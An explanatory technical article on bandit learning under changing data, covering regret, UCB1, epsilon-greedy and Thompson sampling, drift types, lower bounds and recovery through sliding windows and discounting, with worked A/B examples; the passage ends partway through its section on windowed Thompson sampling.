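# How bandit learners handle changing data: forgetting, change detection and fallback to a safe action

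## What is a bandit learner, and what does drift do to its data?

A bandit problem is a problem of repeated choice with partial feedback. In each round, a learner picks one of a few actions and sees only that action's reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler who doesn't know the machines' payout rates can find the best one only by playing them, which means spending some coins on poor machines. Much of the literature therefore calls the actions "arms" and a choice a "pull".

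Statisticians first studied the problem in 1933, for clinical trials, and websites now face it when they choose which ad to show. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses banner ads as a standard case, in which each ad is an action and a click is a reward of 1. The partial feedback makes this harder than ordinary prediction. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was, but a website that shows a visitor one ad never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on another.

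A learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from its past choices and rewards. The usual score for a policy is regret, the reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write it as nμ* − Σ μⱼ E[Tⱼ(n)], where n is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best action, μⱼ is that of action j, and E[Tⱼ(n)] is the expected number of times the policy takes action j. Each time the policy takes an inferior action, expected regret grows by the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. If action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 60%, the gap is 0.3, and a policy that takes B 50 times in 1,000 rounds has an expected regret of 15 successes. Auer and colleagues used this pair as their first test case and considered it easy because the gap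 is wide.

### Three standard policies

A learner that always takes the action with the best record so far can get stuck on an inferior one. Russo and colleagues describe three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a learner that starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises above 0.5 and later settles near 0.7. The other two estimates stay at 0.5, so the learner may never try either action.

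Epsilon-greedy fixes this by taking a random action with probability ε and the action with the best average otherwise. With ε at 10% and two actions, a learner that has correctly ranked A above B still pulls B in 5% of rounds. Its regret therefore grows linearly, by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 successes per round, or 15 per 1,000 rounds, for as long as it runs.

Auer and colleagues showed that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the round number. If ε = 100/n, for example, it is 10% at round 1,000 and 1% at round 10,000. Between those two rounds, the random trials pull B about 115 times, compared with 450 if ε stays at 10%. To get this saving, the user has to know at least roughly the gap between the best action and the runner-up, because the right constant depends on it. In their simulations, a well-tuned schedule almost always did best, but performance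 deteriorated fast when the tuning was bad.

UCB1 uses no randomness. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound", and the learner picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is now the number of times the learner has pulled that particular action. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the learner has pulled A 900 times, with an average of 0.9, and B 100 times, with an average of 0.6. Since 2 ln 1,000 is about 13.8, A's bonus is √(13.8/900), or 0.12, and B's is √(13.8/100), or 0.37. The totals are 1.02 and 0.97, so the learner picks A. With 925 pulls of A and only 75 of B, B's bonus would be 0.43 and B would win, 1.03 to 1.02.

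Because the logarithm keeps rising, UCB1 never stops choosing B entirely, but it chooses it less and less often. Auer and colleagues proved that each inferior action with gap Δ adds at most 8 ln n / Δ, plus a small constant, to the expected regret. For A and B, this bound is about 308 lost successes in 100,000 rounds, while epsilon-greedy with a fixed 10% exploration rate would lose about 1,500.

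Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each action's unknown success rate. When rewards are successes and failures, the Beta distribution is the convenient choice. Its two parameters both start at 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A success adds 1 to the first parameter of the action taken, and a failure adds 1 to the second. The other actions' parameters don't change. In each round, the learner draws one random rate from every action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw.

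Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions, which have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls, 400 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The 0.18 is the share of the third action's distribution, Beta(3, 4), that lies above 0.6, the first action's success rate. One more success would raise that share to about 0.29, and one more failure would cut it to about 0.10. So the learner explores where a few results could still change the ranking. Epsilon-greedy would give the second action as many random trials as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third could still be the best.

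### What happens when the rates move

All of this assumes that success rates are "fixed over time", as they are in the tutorial's set-up. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* that most work on bandits makes the same assumption, although it rarely holds in practice.

In the earlier example, A's rate is 90% and B's is 60%. After the learner has pulled A 1,000 times, A's rate falls to 30%, while B's stays at 60%. The round in which A's rate falls is the change point, and from then on B is the better action by 30 percentage points.

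The old results stay in A's average. After 100 pulls at the new rate, A's expected record is 930 successes in 1,100 pulls, an average of 85%, although the true rate is now 30%. A learner that relies on this average has a stale policy, meaning one still based on data from before the change. With plain averaging, it would take about 1,000 pulls at the new rate for A's average to fall to B's 60%.

Some changes leave no trace in the learner's data. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, point out that an action's rewards can change while nobody is playing it. If A had stayed at 90% and B had risen to 100%, a learner that had settled on A would have collected the same results as before and had no reason to try B again. A fall in the favourite action's rewards shows up in the data, but a rise in a neglected action's rewards shows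 up only if the policy still tries that action.

### Kinds of drift

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in how inputs (or actions) relate to results. Most research on it concerns prediction, where a model predicts a label y from an input X. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish "real" drift, a change in what the inputs imply, from "virtual" drift, a change in the inputs alone. Drift is real if, after a new strain of a disease appears, the same symptoms indicate a different illness. It is virtual if a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data, but the same readings still imply the same weather.

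The distinction also applies to bandits when the learner sees some information, called a context, before it chooses. For this case, Gerogiannis and colleagues allow changes over time in both the distribution of contexts and the function that gives the average reward for each context and action.

To a learner that does not see the context, a change in the mix of customers can look the same as a change in how customers respond. For example, A might always succeed with one kind of customer and succeed 20% of the time with another, while B succeeds 60% of the time with both. When the first kind makes up seven-eighths of the customers, A's overall success rate is 90%. When the shares swap, it is 30%. Neither kind of customer has changed, but a learner that cannot tell them apart gets the same data as in the A/B example. A learner that can tell them apart should offer A to the first kind and B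 to the second both before and after the swap, so it has nothing to unlearn.

Drift also differs in speed and shape. For action A the usual kinds would look like this:

| Kind of drift | What happens to A's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Sudden | 90% in one round, 30% in the next |
| Gradual | Some rounds at 90% and some at 30%, with more and more at 30% |
| Incremental | A slide through 89%, 88% and so on down to 30% |
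| Recurring | 90% until autumn, 30% through the winter, 90% again in spring |

Khan and Sadaoui give the pandemic's effect on shopping as an example of sudden drift, the slow decline of machinery as gradual drift, fraudsters' step-by-step move to newer techniques as incremental drift, and holiday spending as recurring drift. Some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift, but *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes the two by the process that generates the data. In gradual drift, an old and a new process coexist for a time, while in incremental drift a single process changes a little at every step.

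*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) found that formal definitions of these labels depend on subjective thresholds, such as how quick a change must be to count as sudden. It proposed measuring a drift's magnitude and duration instead. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) similarly defines a drift by its start and end points, so a sudden drift has a width of zero. The fall in the A/B example has a magnitude of 0.6 and no duration, which makes it simpler than many real drifts.

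### Dynamic regret and two models of change

Once the best action can change, "the best action" no longer names a single benchmark. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, contrast a static oracle, which must stick to the one action that does best over the whole run, with a dynamic oracle, which takes the best action in every round. Dynamic regret is the reward a learner loses against the dynamic oracle:

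Σ (μₜ* − μₜ(aₜ)), summed over the rounds t,

where μₜ* is the highest average reward on offer in round t, and μₜ(aₜ) is that of the action the learner took.

For A and B, the choice of benchmark makes a large difference to the regret. Over 1,000 rounds before the change and 1,000 after it, a learner that always chooses A can expect 900 + 300 = 1,200 successes. Always choosing B also yields 1,200, so the learner has no regret against the best single action. The dynamic oracle collects 900 + 600 = 1,500, so the learner's dynamic regret is 300.

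The minimum dynamic regret a learner can guarantee depends on how much the rates can change, and theorists limit this change in two main ways. Garivier and Moulines assume that the rates stay constant except for a number of sudden changes, at rounds the learner does not know. They prove that no policy can then guarantee dynamic regret of a lower order than √T over T rounds.

Besbes and colleagues instead limit total variation. For each pair of neighbouring rounds, they take the largest change in any action's average reward, and they require these changes to sum to at most a budget V. A's fall from 90% to 30% adds 0.6 to this sum, whether it happens at once or in 600 steps of 0.1 percentage points. The sudden fall has 1 change point and the slow one has 600, so the budget suits slow drift better than a count of change points does.

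With K actions, T rounds and a variation budget V, the lower bound on dynamic regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Ignoring K and constant factors, the bound can be derived by dividing the run into batches of m rounds and making one randomly chosen action in each batch better than the rest by about 1/√m. That edge is too small to identify reliably within m rounds, so every policy loses about m × 1/√m = √m per batch, or T/√m over all T/m batches. Shorter batches increase the total loss, but each new batch uses about 1/√m of the budget, so the batches fit within V only if m is at least about (T/V)^(2/3). With m at that minimum, the loss T/√m becomes V^(1/3) T^(2/3). If V grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and no learner can guarantee that its average regret per round will shrink to zero.

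Dynamic regret also has a weakness, because it can keep growing even when no learner could do better. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, describe a bandit with two actions. The first always has an 80% chance of success. For the second, a fair coin flip sets the success rate to either 0 or 1 each round. An oracle that sees the coin averages 0.9 successes per round. A learner can't see it, so the best it can do is always take the first action and average 0.8, and its dynamic regret still grows by 0.1 per round forever. The second action's results are also indistinguishable from those of an action with a constant 50% success rate, so the same bandit can be described as either changing or stable.

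The table above has the same ambiguity. Suppose A's success rate is chosen independently at random in each round, either the old rate or the new one, and the odds shift slowly. The successes and failures would look exactly like those of a steady slide. But each switch between 90% and 30% would use 0.6 of a variation budget, while the entire slide uses only 0.6. Dynamic regret is most informative when rates stay constant long enough for a learner to estimate them, as they do in the A/B example.

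### A cheap action and a safe one

Many practical choices are between a more costly action and one that may miss a failure. *Quality-preserving Model for Electronics Production Quality Tests Reduction* (Haneefa, Lazebnik and Peretz-Andersson, 2026) studies a factory that can run either its full set of tests or a shorter plan on each circuit board. The full set is the safe action, which is trusted but costly. The shorter plan is the cheap action, which saves testing time but may pass a faulty board. A failure that the cheap action misses is an escape, and a policy's failure exposure is the expected number or cost of its escapes.

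In this setting, drift occurs when a new kind of defect appears that only the omitted tests would catch, so a shorter plan that was harmless last month starts letting defects through. In the A/B example, the learner observes A's failure in the same round, but here a defect that escapes looks like a pass. A learner that keeps choosing the shorter plan saves money on testing in every round, and its own results may give little sign that the escaped defects now cost more than it saves. The safe action removes that risk at full price, so the learner needs some evidence of when to use it.

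That evidence is often an instability signal, a running measurement such as the recent pass rate that may show when production conditions have become unstable. Bandit theorists also use "instability" to mean the variation between runs in how often a learner pulls each action. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (Chen and Lu, 2026) and *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Ye and Zhong, 2026) show that keeping this variation low conflicts with keeping regret low, even when no rate ever changes.

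## Why does a policy learned on stable data fail after a change?

A learner that has settled on action A can go wrong in two ways when success rates change. If A's rate falls, the learner sees the failures, but its old results outweigh them. If the rate of another action, B, rises, the learner may not find out for a long time because it rarely takes B. Epsilon-greedy, UCB1 and Thompson sampling can all have both problems, but to very different degrees.

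### When the favoured action gets worse

A little algebra gives the time a plain average needs to recover. Suppose the learner has pulled A n times at a success rate of p₀. A's rate then falls to p₁, which is below the rival's rate q. After m further pulls, A's expected average is

(n p₀ + m p₁) / (n + m).

Setting this equal to q and solving for m gives

m = n(p₀ − q) / (q − p₁).

In the A/B example, m = 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.3) = 1,000 further pulls. The recovery time is proportional to n, so a learner that had pulled A 100,000 times would need another 100,000 pulls to switch to B.

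A smaller fall takes longer to correct. If A fell only to 50%, the learner would need 3,000 pulls, and if A fell to zero it would need 500. For a learner that uses plain averages, the total loss is the same in all these cases. Each pull of A after the change loses q − p₁ successes relative to B, so m pulls lose m(q − p₁) = n(p₀ − q). This is 300 successes here, the same number that A had gained over B before the change.

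Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) call this mechanism "belief inertia" in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*. The formula assumes that the learner takes A in every round, but none of the three standard policies does exactly that.

Epsilon-greedy comes closest. With ε at 10% it takes A in 95% of rounds, so the 1,000 pulls take about 1,050 rounds. Its random trials of B don't speed this up, since they only confirm that B succeeds 60% of the time. The time of the switch also varies by chance, because B's average rests on about 100 pulls and is typically off by five percentage points. If it is five points too high, the switch comes after about 700 pulls of A, and if it is five points too low, after about 1,400.

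UCB1 shifts to B gradually. By the time it has pulled A 1,000 times, it has pulled B about 80 times. As A's average falls, B's larger bonus leads UCB1 to choose B more often. If all averages follow their expected values, UCB1 pulls A about 590 times and B about 410 times in the first 1,000 rounds after the change, and loses about 180 successes. It still needs 1,000 more pulls of A before the two averages are equal, but it spreads them over about 2,900 rounds.

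Thompson sampling shifts to B slowly at first, then faster. Suppose B has succeeded in 12 of 20 pulls, so its distribution is Beta(13, 9). While A's draws stay close to 90%, B's draw exceeds them about once in 10,500 rounds. After 200 pulls at the new rate, A's average is 80% and B's chance of being picked is only 1.4%. After 500 pulls, A's average is 70% and B's chance is about 15%.

Standard Thompson sampling assumes a fixed rate, so every new result narrows its distribution around a mixture of the old and new rates. After 100 pulls at the new rate of 30%, A's distribution has a mean of 84.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which puts the true rate about 50 standard deviations below the mean.

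Engineers who build bandits into AI systems report the same problem. *AEL* (2026), which uses Thompson sampling to choose among five policies for an AI agent, describes the standard posterior as "dominated by past data". *Ballad* (2026), which uses bandits to choose among language models, says plain UCB responds slowly to drift because it averages over all time.

### When a neglected action gets better

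Now suppose A stays at 90% and B rises from 60% to 100% at round 10,000. The learner loses 0.1 successes per round until it switches.

For UCB1, the waiting time follows from its bonus. Ignoring A's own bonus, UCB1 tries B whenever 0.6 + √(2 ln t / n) reaches 0.9, where n is the number of times it has pulled B. With a gap of Δ between the two averages, this keeps n close to 2 ln t / Δ². The count therefore grows by 2 / (tΔ²) per round, which means one trial of B every

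tΔ² / 2

rounds. At round 10,000 with a gap of 0.3, that is one trial in 450 rounds. At round 100,000 it would be one in 4,500, so the longer conditions have been stable, the longer a change can go unnoticed.

Once UCB1 tries B, it switches quickly. It has about 205 old results for B, so one success raises B's average by 0.0019 and lowers its bonus by only 0.0007. B's total rises, so UCB1 pulls B again, and this repeats. UCB1 loses at most about 45 successes because of the change.

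Epsilon-greedy tries B once in 20 rounds no matter how long it has been running, which loses a constant 0.015 successes per round. These trials keep providing evidence of the change, but the learner averages the new results with about 500 old ones for B, which average 60%. Lifting the overall average to 90% takes 500 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1,500 further pulls of B, or 30,000 rounds at one pull in 20.

Thompson sampling almost never tries B. With B's record at 12 successes in 20 pulls, the learner chooses it about once in 10,500 rounds. If that pull succeeds, the expected wait for the next one falls only to about 6,800 rounds. The expected waits total more than 30,000 rounds before the learner chooses B regularly.

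That record is one possible history, but theory gives a similar result for the average over many runs. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) plot Thompson sampling's regret beside a classical lower bound that grows with ln T in *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems*. Thompson sampling approaches this bound in long stable runs. At round 10,000 in the A/B example, the bound corresponds to one trial of B in about 3,100 rounds, compared with one in 450 for UCB1.

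Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, simulated such a hidden improvement with ten actions. At first, action 1 succeeded 20% of the time and the others 10%. Then action 2 rose to 80% and the other eight to 20%, while action 1 stayed at 20%. Over 1,600 runs, Thompson sampling did poorly. A learner that also tried actions at random, regardless of what it believed, did better.

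Both problems appear in a 10,000-round simulation of UCB1 by Garivier and Moulines. Two actions had constant success rates of 50% and 30%. A third succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. UCB1 reacted very fast to the rise because it had tried the third action so rarely that the action's bonus was large. After the fall, it took very long to return to the first action. By the recovery formula, after about 2,000 pulls at 90%, the third action's plain average needs 2,000 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 8,000 further pulls to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

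### Why low regret in stable conditions has a price

Garivier and Moulines proved that any policy that explores very little when the data is stable must lose a lot of reward in some cases where the data changes.

They start with a stable bandit in which action 1 is the best and action K is an inferior one, with average rewards μ(1) and μ(K). They then cut the T rounds into blocks of equal length. In one block, picked at random, they replace action K's rewards with better ones, whose average exceeds μ(1) by δ. The theorem compares the policy's expected regret in the stable bandit, E[R], with its expected regret in the altered one, E*[R]. It also uses two other quantities:

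- E[N] is the expected number of times the policy pulls action K in the stable bandit.
- α is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between action K's old and new reward distributions, a measure of how easily one pull tells them apart.

For any policy with 64/(9α) ≤ E[N] ≤ T/(4α), and a suitable block length, the theorem states that

E*[R] ≥ C × T / E[R], where C = 32δ(μ(1) − μ(K)) / (27α).

The proof uses the fact that the altered block looks different from the stable bandit only in the rounds when the policy pulls action K. If the policy pulls K only a few times in a block, it can't reliably tell that anything has changed, so it keeps avoiding K and loses δ in nearly every round of the block.

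The most damaging block is about as long as it can be while the change stays hard to detect. In the proof this length is 16T / (9αE[N]), so it doubles if the policy pulls action K half as often. The last step writes E[N] in terms of regret, since each pull of action K adds μ(1) − μ(K) to the regret in the stable bandit.

The constant C is less reliable than the rest of the formula. The maximisation in the proof yields 16/27 where the theorem has 32/27, and further factors reduce it again. The relation between the two regrets does not depend on the exact value of C.

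In the A/B example, suppose B rises from 60% to 95%, which makes α about 0.56. The most damaging block then contains only about three pulls of B. If a policy pulls B 205 times in 10,000 stable rounds, as UCB1 does, that block can last about 160 rounds. If it pulls B only 20 times, the block can last about 1,600.

UCB1's regret on stable data grows in proportion to log T, so its regret in the worst changing case grows at least in proportion to T / log T. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, log T grows by half, while T / log T grows 67-fold. The bound also implies that no policy can guarantee regret of a lower order than √T, because if its expected regret on stable data, E[R], is of a lower order than √T, its regret in the worst changing case is at least of order T / E[R], which is higher than √T.

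Lecture notes from the University of Washington discuss a simpler textbook version of this result. In long enough runs of T rounds, there is a bandit with at most two changes on which the policy loses at least T / (22 × its regret on stable data). A policy that loses 100 successes in 1,000,000 stable rounds can therefore lose at least about 450 when rates change, and one that loses only 10 can lose at least about 4,500. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) has since derived improved lower bounds for this type of bandit.

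### Why frequent trials are not enough

The theorem gives only a very weak bound for epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε, because the policy's regret on stable data grows in proportion to T and T / E[R] therefore stays constant. Mendelson and Tadmor showed that a single change can still cause regret of at least T/8, whatever the value of ε.

In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 2 gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. Each early trial of action 2 adds a zero to its average, so the learner needs as many trials after the change as it made before it to bring that average up to 0.5. Random trials occur at the same rate in both halves, so there is at least a 50% chance that the average has not risen above 0.5 by the end. Raising ε, the rate of random trials, adds more trials after the change but also more zeros before it.

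Mendelson and Tadmor also found a case in which UCB1 fails to detect a large improvement. For example, with two actions and 10,000 rounds, both actions could give no reward for the first 1,250 rounds, so the learner would pull each 625 times. Action 1 would then start to give a reward of 1, and action 2 a reward of 0.18.

The two actions are tied at that moment, so in half of all runs the learner pulls action 2 next. That action's average starts to rise, and the learner stays with it. Action 1 still has an average of zero, and after 625 pulls its bonus never exceeds 0.172 in a run of this length. This is too small for the learner to choose action 1 again, so it loses 0.82 per round for the remaining 8,750 rounds, or about 7,200 in total.

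With K actions and T rounds, a single change can provably give UCB a regret of more than 0.3(1 − 1/K)T, provided that T > 32K ln T. For two actions, that is 15% of the largest possible reward. These are worst cases, with noiseless rewards chosen to mislead the learner. But the policies themselves cause the difficulty, because EXP3.S, a policy designed for changing rewards, keeps its regret close to √T on every bandit with at most one change.

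### When Thompson sampling explores too much

In the examples so far, Thompson sampling tries B too rarely because it assumes that rates never change. It can also try an action too often, even when it is given an exact model of how rates change. *Nonstationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Van Roy and Xu, 2023) gives an example with two actions. The first has a known success rate of 99%. The second has a success rate of either 100% or 0%, with equal odds, and in each round there is a 99% chance that this rate is redrawn at random.

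The best policy is to take the first action every round. Trying the second action reveals its current state, but that state will probably be gone by the next round. Thompson sampling doesn't account for this. At least 49.5% of the time, it draws a success rate of 100% for the second action and takes it, because 100% is higher than the first action's 99%.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022), another version of the paper, illustrates the same point with coins that pay a dollar for heads. Thompson sampling earns at most 75 cents per round, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents.

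The loss grows with the number of unreliable coins, even if nearly all of them are worthless. Suppose each unknown coin has only a 1% chance of being a winner when it is redrawn. With 500 coins, Thompson sampling still draws 100% for at least one of them in more than 99% of rounds, so it nearly always tosses an unknown coin. As the number of coins grows, its earnings drop below 2 cents per round. Liu, Van Roy and Xu proved that the gap can come arbitrarily close to the whole dollar.

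These coins change far faster than most real systems, so the example is weak evidence of how often Thompson sampling fails in this way. But it does isolate the cause of the failure. Thompson sampling explores according to its uncertainty about the current rates and ignores how long what it learns will stay true. Predictive sampling, the alternative proposed in the same paper, accounts for this.

### How the standard policies perform in simulations

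*Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (van den Akker, Weber and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the travel website Booking.com, adds drift to an open-source framework for testing bandits. In the simulator, the expected reward depends on the user, the action and a set of coefficients that link the two. Drift changes the coefficients, but the original ones keep a weight of 0.3, so part of what the learner knows remains valid.

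They ran epsilon-greedy with ε at 10%, Thompson sampling, and versions of UCB and Thompson sampling that use information about the user. For comparison, they also ran Thompson sampling and a random policy without drift. One experiment had a single abrupt drift about halfway through, after 25,000 steps according to the text, but from step 20,000 to step 25,000 according to the graph's caption. The other experiment switched between two seasons every 5,000 steps, for a total of 50,000 steps.

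In both experiments, the reward curves of all four learners dropped sharply when the drift began. None recovered within a "reasonable" time, which van den Akker and colleagues defined as about as long as the learner had needed to reach its original performance. The recovery formula suggests that relearning is much slower than learning from scratch because new results have to outweigh 20,000 steps of old ones.

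In the seasonal experiment, the learners eventually levelled off below the performance of Thompson sampling without drift. Plain averages would produce this pattern because they blend the seasons. If A alternated between 90% and 30%, its average would settle near B's 60%, and a learner using these averages would rate the two about equally in both seasons.

The experiment is only a demonstration, and its results appear as curves without exact figures. Veness and colleagues compared policies more systematically, giving every action a new random success rate at each change and varying the average time between changes. The table gives each policy's regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

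| Average rounds between changes | UCB1, 2 actions | Thompson sampling, 2 actions | UCB1, 10 actions | Thompson sampling, 10 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 75% | 97% | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 87% | 28% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 60% | 19% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 14% | 4% | 7% |

With two actions and a change every 100 rounds, Thompson sampling did barely better than chance. UCB1 had lower regret in every row, probably because it tries inferior actions more often. This extra exploration doesn't always reduce regret. With 50 actions and a change only every 100,000 rounds, Thompson sampling's regret was 5% of the random policy's and UCB1's was 8%.

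*NCCL-BOT* (2026) offers a more practical test, using bandits to choose settings for NCCL, Nvidia's software for moving data between graphics processors. In runs of 100 rounds on stable data, UCB1 had an average loss of 1.00%. Softmax, a policy that picks actions at random but favours those with better records, had a loss of 0.93%. In a separate test where the best and worst settings swapped places at round 50, UCB1 lost 6.6% against an oracle that always knew the best setting, and softmax lost 31.6%. The stable test did not show which policy would cope better with the change. When the swap was spread over 30 rounds, UCB1's loss rose to 10.9%, while softmax's was about the same, at 32.0%.

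## How far does forgetting old data help?

Plain averages recover slowly after a change because a result from thousands of rounds ago counts as much as the latest one. Forgetting means giving old results less weight. A learner can use a sliding window, which keeps only the results of the last τ rounds, or discounting, which multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round.

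### The update rules

Both methods keep two numbers for each action: N, the number of pulls that still count, and S, the total reward from those pulls. With a window, N and S cover only the last τ rounds. With discounting, the learner multiplies every action's N and S by γ each round. It then adds 1 to N and the new reward to S for the action it just took.

The UCB versions pick the action with the highest value of

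S/N + √(c ln n / N),

where n is the sum of N over all actions, so it never exceeds τ for a window. The constant c sets how much the learner explores, and c = 2 with unlimited memory gives UCB1 again. When rewards are successes and failures, the Thompson sampling versions draw each action's rate from

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S).

If a discounting learner takes the same action in every round, that action's N approaches 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This limit, the learner's effective memory, is 100 rounds for γ = 0.99, 200 for γ = 0.995 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

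If the learner ignores an action, N and S shrink in proportion, so the average S/N stays the same while the uncertainty around it grows. Eventually the learner tries the action again. A window has the same effect more abruptly. After τ rounds without a pull, N is zero and the Beta distribution again makes every rate equally likely.

In the A/B example, A's rate falls from 90% to 30% while B's stays at 60%. Suppose the learner takes A in every round. A window of 200 holds m new results and 200 − m old ones m rounds after the change, so A's expected average drops to B's 60% after 100 rounds. With γ = 0.995, A's expected average is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.995^m, which reaches 60% after about 138 rounds. Unlike with a plain average, these delays don't depend on the length of the stable period before the change.

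The two methods differ more when the fall is small. If A fell only to 59%, the window would need about 194 rounds and the discounted average about 685. After τ rounds, a window contains only new results, while a discounted average always gives the old ones some weight.

Forgetting also helps a learner detect improvements in an option it rarely tries. In the earlier example, Thompson sampling tried B about once in 10,500 rounds. With a window, B's old results eventually expire. Thompson sampling then draws a value for B from the uniform distribution, and that value exceeds A's 90% about once in ten rounds.

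### What forgetting costs when nothing changes

A short memory makes estimates noisier. For an action that succeeds 90% of the time, the standard error of the average is about 0.021 with 200 observations and 0.0095 with 1,000. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, it is about 0.015, because the discounted average still gives some weight to results older than 200 rounds.

An error of 0.021 hardly matters when the other action is 30 percentage points worse, but it matters more when two actions have similar success rates. If A succeeds 90% of the time, a third action succeeds 88% of the time, and each has 100 results in the window, the standard error of the difference is about 0.044, more than twice the true gap. The learner will often rank them wrongly, although each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by only 2 percentage points.

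Repeated trials of poor actions usually cause the larger loss. As B's failures leave the window, the learner has to try B again to replace them. With a window of 200 and c = 2, UCB takes B in about 35 of every 200 rounds for as long as it runs, which loses about 0.05 successes per round. The table shows roughly how many successes UCB loses in 20,000 rounds if all averages follow their expected values.

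| Data that UCB uses | No change | A falls to 30% at round 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rounds | Under 70 | 2,200 |
| Last 1,000 rounds | 470 | 510 |
| Last 200 rounds | 1,040 | 1,050 |

Windows replace a rare, large loss with a small, constant one. With the window of 200, UCB explores so much that the change adds almost no loss. The window of 1,000 does better in both columns because a single change in 20,000 rounds doesn't justify so much exploration. By the same estimate, the shorter window would do better only if falls like this one came more often than about once in 1,500 rounds.

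### How long should the memory be?

The best window length balances two losses. Suppose a run of T rounds has M change points. After each one, the window contains some outdated results for up to τ rounds, so the learner can go wrong in up to Mτ rounds. In the rest of the run, it has to relearn in each window that an inferior action is inferior. That takes on the order of ln τ / Δ² pulls, where Δ is the action's gap to the best one. With T/τ windows in the run, the number of wrong pulls is at most of order

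Mτ + T ln τ / (Δ²τ).

The first term grows with τ and the second shrinks. They balance when τ is proportional to √(T ln T / M), which gives dynamic regret of order √(MT ln T). Garivier and Moulines proved this rate for UCB with a window, and a slightly higher one, √(MT) ln T, for discounted UCB. When the number of changes stays fixed, both rates match Garivier and Moulines's lower bound of √T up to logarithmic factors.

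For slow drift, the variation budget V replaces M. Rates move by about V/T per round on average, so an estimate from a window of τ rounds is out of date by up to about τV/T, and its noise is about 1/√τ. Ignoring constants, these two errors are equal when τ = (T/V)^(2/3), which gives total regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues achieved regret of this order by restarting a learner on a fixed schedule. If A's rate falls steadily from 90% to 30% over 10,000 rounds, V is 0.6 and the formula gives a window of about 650 rounds.

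All these settings depend on M or V, which nobody knows in advance. For windowed UCB, Garivier and Moulines suggested a window of τ = 2√(T ln T / M) rounds. In a run of 100,000 rounds, that is about 2,150 rounds for one change, 960 for five and 215 for 100.

A rough guess for M can still be good enough. If the guess is wrong by a factor of nine, the window is three times too long or too short, because τ depends on the square root of M. One of the two losses then triples and the other falls to a third, so their sum rises by about two-thirds. A window ten times too long or too short makes the sum about five times as large.

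In linear bandits, each action has a list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) describes a gap in the proofs for three published algorithms, which used windows, discounting and scheduled restarts to forget old data. Their regret over T rounds was supposed to grow as T^(2/3) when the weights drift, but the corrected proofs support only T^(3/4). For a million rounds, these rates give 10,000 and about 32,000, before other factors. The paper's own discounting algorithm is simpler and has the same T^(3/4) rate.

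The three algorithms must also be given the total drift in advance. A remedy called "bandits over bandits" uses a second bandit to choose the window length, treating each candidate length as an action and the reward collected over a block of rounds as that action's reward. Another algorithm, MASTER, restarts when a test indicates too much change. It achieves the better T^(2/3) rate without being given the total drift, but only if the set of available actions stays fixed.

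### Thompson sampling with a window or a discount

Researchers used windowed Thompson sampling before it had a correct proof. In *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024), Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò found errors in a 2020 analysis of the Beta version and replaced it with a more general one.

Their proof divides rounds into "learnable" and "unlearnable" ones. A round is learnable if the best action's lowest success rate over the last τ rounds is higher than every other action's highest rate over the same rounds. The expected number of wrong pulls of any action is then at most of order

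U + T ln τ / (Δ²τ),

where U is the number of unlearnable rounds, and Δ is now the smallest margin between those lowest and highest rates in any learnable round.

This analysis doesn't penalise changes that leave the ranking intact. If A's rate moved between 85% and 95% in every round while B stayed at 60%, there would be close to T change points, but every round would be learnable, with A ahead by at least 25 percentage points. When A falls from 90% to 30%, only the next τ rounds are unlearnable. For sudden changes, the result gives the same √(MT ln T) rate as windowed UCB.

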